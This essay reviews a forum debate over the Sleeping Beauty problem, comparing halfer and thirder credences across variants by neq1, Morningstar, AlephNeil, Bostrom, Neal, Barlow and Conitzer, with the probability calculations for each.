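neq1 offered two examples to show that counting awakenings leads somewhere absurd. The one in the post uses a coin that lands Heads 99 times in 100. After Heads the experimenters wake Beauty once, and after Tails they wake her 100 times. In 1,000 runs there would be 990 awakenings after Heads and 10 × 100 = 1,000 after Tails. Heads precedes 990 of 1,990, so a thirder will say just under 1/2. Beauty was 99% sure of Heads on Sunday, she was certain to wake, and now that she has woken she thinks Heads and Tails about equally likely. neq1 asked what would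 happen if Tails brought even more awakenings. With 10,000 of them, the thirder's credence in Heads falls to about 1%.

The example makes the thirder's conclusion more startling but does not expose a new mistake. Someone who already gives Heads a probability of 1/3 for a fair coin will give it about 1/2 here, for the same reason. If Beauty guessed Heads at every awakening, she would be right in 99% of runs but wrong at half of her awakenings. The example does not settle which of those figures should guide her.

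The other example appeared under Morningstar's post. Half of a population has a cancer without symptoms. Doctors pick a person at random, test them and keep the result secret. They wake a healthy person once and a person with cancer nine times, with amnesia in between, and each time ask the person how likely they are to have cancer. If everyone reasons as a thirder, they all say 90%, although only half of them have cancer, whereas halfers would all say 50%. neq1 asked which world contains the more rational people.

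In reply, cupholder considered 100 such people. The 50 healthy ones make 50 statements between them, and the 50 with cancer make 450. A person chosen at random has a 50% chance of having cancer, while a statement chosen at random has a 90% chance of coming from someone with cancer. In "Halfer Country" the people who say 50% have cancer half the time, while in "Thirder Land" a statement of 90% has a 90% chance of coming from someone who is ill. Both populations are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 50% or 90% likely turn out true that often, but Halfer Country is calibrated per person and Thirder Land per statement. cupholder's intuitions favoured the halfer, though with effort cupholder could see it the other way, as with a drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations.

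thomblake had drawn the same line for Beauty. If she guesses Tails every time, she is right on two thirds of the occasions when somebody asks her, but about only half of the tosses. thomblake then gave a reason to prefer counting tosses. Suppose that I ask you about a coin a million times before tossing it once, and it lands Tails. Then I ask once about a second toss, and it lands Heads. Nobody should treat this as a million successes for "Tails" against one for "Heads". The notebook game, in which cousin_it writes your number down twice after Tails, grew out of the cancer example and raises the same doubt: why should it matter how often we express a belief?

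These comparisons support the halfer less than they seem to. You would remember the earlier questions about the coin, and the second entry in the notebook is only a copy. A patient who wakes for the fifth time forms a new judgment, with no evidence of having done so before. Normally we can check a person's calibration without choosing whether to count statements or events, because each event gets about as many statements as any other. In neq1's example, the illness determines how many statements there are, so the result depends on which we count.

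neq1 half conceded this. A population that says 90% is not necessarily less accurate than one that says 50%, neq1 wrote, since that depends on how you score errors. What mattered was whether the patients had received any evidence that could move them from 50% to 90%, and neq1 thought it clear that they had not, because the sick and the healthy all gave the same answer. But people can all respond alike to evidence that they all have, so the sameness of their answers doesn't show that they had none. AlephNeil added that even thirders should return to 50% once the experiment is over. This is what jimrandomh's method gives too, because everyone reaches the end exactly once.

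### Are Monday and Tuesday separate outcomes?

Vladimir_Nesov objected that the tree treats two days of one Tails run as mutually exclusive possibilities, and the same objection applies to the thirder's count. On this view, the only outcomes in the probability space are Heads and Tails, each with probability 1/2, and the separate days should receive neither 1/3 nor neq1's 1/4. Roko replied that the moments are exclusive because a person is only ever in one at a time. Vladimir_Nesov disagreed, arguing that a person who has ruled out Tuesday could not recognise it when it came.

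Barlow starts from nearly the same observation. No event in the two-outcome space has probability 1/3, and "Monday" is not an event in it at all, since an outside observer of the experiment lives through both days. Barlow therefore gives Beauty a larger space, in which each outcome pairs a coin result with the day it is for her now. Beauty can wake on both Monday and Tuesday in one run, but it cannot be both days at one awakening. This answers Vladimir_Nesov's objection for a single awakening. It doesn't settle how a person should carry beliefs from one day to the next, but the drug means Beauty doesn't have to do this.

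The larger space also clears up the dispute over 3/2, which neq1 had derived as the thirder's probability of waking. jimrandomh called it a type error, because "waking" in the thirder's calculation is a range of possible moments rather than something true or false. Morningstar proposed writing waking as {Heads, Tails, Tails}, a collection that includes Tails twice. Its probability is then 3/2, and Bayes' rule still works and gives Heads 1/3. neq1 reasonably asked why anyone would write this as a probability when they meant an expected number.

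In Barlow's framework no probability exceeds 1. Let X be the number of awakenings in a run. The thirder's probability for an event F that concerns the coin is

E(1_F × X) / E(X)

where E stands for the average over runs, and 1_F is 1 if F happens and 0 if it does not. For Heads the numerator is 1/2 × 1 and the denominator is 3/2, which gives 1/3. The 3/2 is the average number of awakenings, as Morningstar said, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. neq1's equation had combined the outside observer's 1/2 for Heads with Beauty's 1/3. They belong to two different assignments of probability, so there was no reason to expect them to fit into one equation.

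The halfer's answer fits into the same space, with 1/2 for Monday after Heads and 1/4 for each day after Tails. Both answers therefore obey the ordinary laws of probability, so those laws don't rule out 1/3 as neq1 hoped they would. To choose between them, Barlow uses principles that link Beauty's credences to the outside observer's. One is that if she learns on which days she wakes in this run, she should think each of those days equally likely to be today. Another is that she should give the coin the same probability as the outside observer does. A third is that if the observer rings her cell on a particular day and she answers, they should agree about the coin, because they can share everything they know.

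Barlow proves that no assignment of credences can satisfy all three principles when the number of awakenings depends on chance. If Beauty keeps the principles about equally likely days and the telephone call, her credence in Heads must be 1/3. She can keep 1/2 and still treat the two Tails days alike, but then she must disagree with the caller about the coin even after they have shared everything they know.

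## Altered experiments that put pressure on each answer

The laws of probability permit both 1/2 and 1/3, so each side altered the experiment to try to show that the other's answer has unacceptable consequences. The only change in one version is that the experimenters tell Beauty what day it is after she answers on Monday.

### Learning that it is Monday

On waking, a thirder gives 1/3 to Monday after Heads and 1/3 to Monday after Tails. When she learns that it is not Tuesday, those two remain equal, and her credence in Heads rises to 1/2. A halfer who uses neq1's tree starts with 1/2 and 1/4 for the same two cases. The usual rule for learning then gives her

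P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Lewis accepted this result, though it is uncomfortable. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday whichever way the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it on Monday night. She would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land Heads. Neal finds this ridiculous, because Beauty is in the same position as any well-rested person predicting a coin toss. Elga's argument for 1/3 relies on her saying 1/2 here.

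Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, made the discomfort worse. In his Extreme Sleeping Beauty, Tails brings a million further awakenings after Monday, 1,000,001 in all. A halfer who spreads half her credence evenly over them must say, on learning that it is Monday,

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,001) = 1,000,001/1,000,002

Bostrom also described a version with a bet. Beauty learns that it is Monday, and the experimenters offer her a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land Heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and wakes on a million more days, with no more bets. By his figures, a halfer who follows Lewis is 99.8% sure of ten Heads and expects to gain about $798 from the bet. The chance of ten Heads is 1 in 1,024, so people who accept lose about $99,900 on average. This is harder for a halfer to explain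 away than Neal's bet, since Beauty bets only once however the coins land.

The same experiment is also a problem for thirders. Before anyone tells her the day, a thirder gives Heads a probability of only 1/1,000,002. Bostrom compared her to a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe, because the one with a trillion times as many observers must be about a trillion times as likely.

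neq1's post quoted only the objection to 1/2, and replied that the answer depends on why Beauty was told. Suppose the experimenters always tell her on Monday. She was certain to hear it, so neq1 held that her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Now suppose that they name the day at just one awakening in each run, and that after Tails they choose that awakening at random. Hearing "Monday" is then certain after Heads and has a chance of 1 in 1,000,001 after Tails. She should be almost sure of Heads, and neq1 saw nothing implausible in that, since she has strong evidence about a toss that has already happened.

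A thirder can agree about the random announcement, because Beauty hears "Monday" at most once in a run, so nothing is counted twice. The difficulty arises when the announcement always comes. One commenter told neq1 to apply the tree's numbers to that case, which makes Beauty almost certain of Heads. In the ordinary experiment, the same numbers give Heads a probability of 2/3 once Beauty learns that it is Monday. A halfer who accepts that figure is a Lewisian halfer, and one who keeps Heads at 1/2 is a double halfer. neq1 gave the double halfer's answer, even though the tree's numbers are those of a Lewisian halfer.

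The conflict comes from two ways of describing what Beauty knows. neq1's Bayes calculation used only the fact that she wakes at least once during the experiment. If the experimenters always announce Monday, she is just as certain to hear the announcement at least once, so she again learns nothing about the coin. In the tree, however, "it is Monday now" can be more or less likely, and it is more likely after Heads. Morningstar objected that Beauty wakes on Monday for certain either way, so Monday should not favour Heads. neq1 agreed that she was certain to wake then, but answered that a randomly selected awakening is more likely to be on Monday after Heads than after Tails. This is a Lewisian halfer's reply, and it leads to a probability of 2/3 for Heads once Beauty learns it is Monday.

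The commenter Jonathan_Graehl tried to turn the Monday case into a proof that neq1 was wrong. Let h be Beauty's credence in Heads when she wakes, and m her credence that it is Monday. Jonathan_Graehl assumed that Heads has probability 1/2 if it is Monday, and it has probability 0 if it is Tuesday, so

h = m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × 0 = m/2

A second equation seemed to fix both numbers, until Sniffnoy found a mistake in the algebra. Once corrected, it was the same as the first, h = m × 1/2, where h is Beauty's credence in Heads when she wakes and m is her credence that it is Monday. The argument therefore doesn't prove 1/3, but it shows what 1/2 would require. If h is 1/2, then m is 1, and Beauty is certain that it is Monday, which no halfer believes. A Lewisian halfer rejects the assumption that her credence in Heads should be 1/2 once she learns it is Monday, and uses 2/3 instead, which gives 3/4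 × 2/3 = 1/2. neq1 accepted that assumption. Combined with the tree's 3/4 for Monday, it would make her credence in Heads 3/8 when she wakes.

To avoid this, a double halfer has to say that Beauty's credence in Heads after hearing "Monday" need not match her earlier credence in Heads on the supposition that it was Monday. Bostrom defends this position, with the same numbers as neq1, and calls it a hybrid model. Before the announcement, Beauty's credence in Heads, supposing that it is Monday and she doesn't know it, is 2/3. After the announcement, she is at a different moment, one at which she does know it. She could not have given any credence beforehand to being at such a moment, because she could tell that she didn't know the day. She therefore has no earlier credence to match and can say 1/2.

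This removes the contradiction, but one could say the same of anything she learns, because anyone who learns something goes from a moment of not knowing it to a moment of knowing it. Bostrom replies that the change matters only in special cases. He includes this one largely because the other answers have bad consequences. Neal objects that the model works only if Beauty compares her situation with a very narrow class of others, and that nothing justifies choosing that class.

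A bookmaker who knows no more than Beauty can also exploit the hybrid model. At each awakening, he offers her a bet that counts only if it is Monday. She wins $10 if the coin lands Heads and loses $20 if it lands Tails. By her credences the bet is fair, since 1/2 × 10 − 1/4 × 20 = 0. Once they have both learned that it is Monday, he offers her an even bet of $15 on Tails, which she also considers fair. If she takes both bets, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands.

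Bostrom says she should refuse the first bet, because after Tails she would accept it on two days. This sounds strange because the Tuesday bet pays nothing, but the halfer's method of valuing both Tails answers together also implies that she should refuse, since 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −$5. So a double halfer can avoid the loss if she doesn't use her credences to decide each awakening's bet separately.

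### Awakenings that might not happen

Morningstar raised a different objection, that the halfer answer is discontinuous. A halfer's credence in Heads is 1/2 whether Tails brings two awakenings or two million. But if Heads brought no awakenings, a Beauty who woke would know that the coin had landed Tails. Her credence in Heads therefore jumps from 1/2 to 0 when the number of awakenings after Heads goes from one to none, and Morningstar thought that a good theory should not need a special rule for that case. neq1 was comfortable with the jump.

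I think neq1 was right not to worry. The number of awakenings after Heads jumps from one to none, but the chance of waking can fall gradually. Suppose the experimenters wake Beauty with probability p after Heads and always wake her after Tails. A halfer's credence in Heads is then p/(1 + p), which falls smoothly from 1/2 to 0 as p falls from 1 to 0.

Morningstar also replaced Beauty's two awakenings with two people. In Sleeping Twins, you and an identical copy of you are asleep in identical rooms. One of you, chosen at random, wakes if the coin lands Heads, and both of you wake if it lands Tails. If you wake, you should assign Heads a probability of 1/3, because you had a 1/2 chance of waking after Heads but were certain to wake after Tails.

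Neal describes a version with no sedatives or copies. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. If it lands Heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child and know how he decided, but you have never seen the guidebook either. Neal says the probability that you are his only child is 1/3. If you then learn that your city comes first, it rises to 1/2, just as a thirder's credence in Heads does when she learns that it is Monday.

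Halfers can accept all these figures, as they can with AlephNeil's ten sleepers, and still say 1/2 in the original problem, because there Beauty was going to wake however the coin landed. Neal suggests thinking of the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two "children" of the woman who went to sleep on Sunday. A halfer has no reason to accept that comparison unless she already doubts that the two are one person who was certain to wake.

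Morningstar had a better example, Probabilistic Sleeping Beauty, which starts from a case that the two sides agree about and changes it step by step into one that they dispute. The experimenters fix a number k from 1 to 20, put Beauty to sleep, toss a coin and roll a twenty-sided die. If the coin lands Tails, they wake her on day k. If it lands Heads, they wake her only if the die shows k, and they do it on day 1. She never wakes more than once, so

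P(Heads | she wakes) = (1/20 × 1/2) / (1/20 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/21

neq1 and Morningstar both gave this answer. neq1 then asked what happens if the experimenters fix m different numbers instead of one. After Tails they wake her on all m of those days, and after Heads they wake her once if the die shows any of the m numbers. neq1 calculated m/(20 + m). Morningstar said that the answer was still 1/21.

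| Numbers fixed (m) | Chance of waking after Heads | Awakenings after Tails | neq1's credence in Heads | Morningstar's credence in Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 1 | 1/21 | 1/21 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 2 | 1/11 | 1/21 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 10 | 1/3 | 1/21 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1/2 | 1/21 |

With all twenty numbers fixed, Beauty wakes once after Heads and twenty times after Tails. This is the original problem with more awakenings, and each side ends up giving the answer it started with.

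neq1 compares the chances that she wakes at least once, which are m/20 after Heads and 1 after Tails. Morningstar compares the expected numbers of awakenings, which are m/20 and m. With one number fixed, the two methods cannot differ. With two, Morningstar treats the experiment as two single-number experiments that share a coin and a die. Beauty cannot tell which of them has woken her, but she should say 1/21 in either, so she should say 1/21. neq1 replied that Bayes' rule gives 1/11 and that Morningstar was arguing backwards from intuition. Morendil also accepted 1/11 for this case. But both of them were using Bayes' rule. They disagreed about whether "the first number woke me" and "the second number woke me" are rival possibilities, since after Tails both numbers wake her in the same run.

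neq1's method has a strange result if Beauty can find out which number woke her. Suppose that the experimenters leave a card by the bed with the number on it. The chance that a particular number ever wakes her is 1/20 after Heads and 1 after Tails. By neq1's method she should therefore say 1/21 when she reads the card, whichever number is on it. She says 1/11 while the card is face down, knowing that she will say 1/21 when she turns it over.

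Morningstar raised a similar difficulty, in which the one-number experiment is run twenty times and Beauty cannot tell the runs apart. neq1 replied, as with AlephNeil's two-week problem, that Beauty has different information, and admitted not having worked through the mathematics.

### A symbol on the wall

AlephNeil had an argument that works like the card, but in the original experiment. Before it begins, somebody randomly assigns the symbols alpha and beta to Monday and Tuesday, without telling Beauty which is which. Whenever she wakes, she sees that day's symbol. Suppose she sees alpha. After Heads there was a 1/2 chance that she would wake on the alpha day, and after Tails she was certain to. So

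P(Heads | she wakes on the alpha day) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

If she sees beta, the same calculation gives 1/3 again. AlephNeil thought it obvious that a meaningless symbol in the room could make no difference, so Beauty should also say 1/3 without one.

Normally that last step would be safe. If you will see exactly one of two things, and either would bring your credence to 1/3, your credence should be 1/3 already, because it has to be an average of the two. But here the two pieces of evidence can both be true of the same run. Beauty wakes on the alpha day in 3/4 of runs and on the beta day in 3/4 of runs, and after Tails she wakes on both. Adding up the Heads cases gives

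1/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

Each Heads run appears only once in this sum, because she sees only one symbol after Heads. The weights add up to 3/2 instead of 1, so the sum is not an average. A halfer can therefore say 1/2 before looking at the wall and 1/3 afterwards without breaking any law of probability. The position is still peculiar, because she knows before she looks that either symbol will lower her probability for Heads.

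AlephNeil was also uneasy about the argument because a halfer should surely be able to produce an equally rigorous one. A Lewisian halfer can do so by taking her evidence to be that she sees alpha now. The chance of that is 1/2 after Heads and 1/2 after Tails, so her credence in Heads remains 1/2. The argument works only against a halfer who replaces "I see alpha now" with "I see alpha at some point in this run", as neq1 replaced "I am awake now" with "I wake at least once".

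An earlier version of AlephNeil's argument had a clock in place of the symbols. The experimenters wake Beauty at a random time each day, and she sees the time when she wakes. Suppose that there are N equally likely times, chosen separately for each day. The chance that she sees a particular time at least once is 1/N after Heads and (2N − 1)/N² after Tails. On the "at least once" reading, her credence in Heads is then

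N / (3N − 1)

Beauty's answer about the coin depends on N, the number of different times the clock can show. If N is 1, she learns nothing from the clock and her answer is 1/2. Her answer is 2/5 when N is 2 and about 0.338 when N is 24, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows.

Neal's argument works without a clock or a symbol in the room, because any real awakening is full of details that won't be repeated exactly. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate and blood sugar will differ slightly and affect her thoughts. Neal asks how likely it is that Beauty would have precisely these memories and experiences at some time. The probability is tiny, but it is almost exactly twice as high with two awakenings as with one, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3. He calls this method full non-indexical conditioning. Beauty uses everything she knows about what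 the world contains, but not the fact that this experience is happening to her now.

The calculation with the flies is a serious problem for neq1, because it is neq1's own calculation with more of the evidence included. Neal points out that including irrelevant information is always safe, since it leaves the answer unchanged. Including the flies changes the answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so neq1 can't dismiss them as having nothing to do with the coin. neq1 could answer that the thought experiment makes the two awakenings exactly alike, in which case the calculation does give 1/2. But that would defend 1/2 only for a Beauty who notices exactly the same things on both days.

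A 2015 example by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer shows what is wrong with the "at least once" reading. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, with the usual amnesia. Two fair coins are tossed, and she sees the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday. When she wakes and sees Heads, she has to say how likely it is that the two coins match. The other coin is fair and independent of this one, so the answer should be 1/2. But if all she has learned is that she sees Heads at least once, she can rule out only two Tails. Three equally likely results remain, and the coins match in one of them, so she would say 1/3. She would also say 1/3 if she saw Tails, so on Sunday she would already know that her answer would change from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever side she saw.

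Halfers and thirders agree that Beauty always wakes twice in this experiment. Neal's method gets the right answer because Beauty has two chances of having exactly this experience if both coins show Heads, but only one if the coins differ. A Lewisian halfer also gets it right, by reasoning that Beauty is certain to be looking at Heads now if both coins show Heads, and has a 1/2 chance of it if only one does. Two Heads is therefore as likely as the two mixed pairs together.

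A halfer therefore has good reason to give up neq1's "at least once" and rely on the tree. She can then answer 1/2 for Conitzer's coins, and 1/2 whichever symbol she sees on the wall. But on Monday she must assign a probability of 2/3 to Heads for a coin that nobody has tossed yet.
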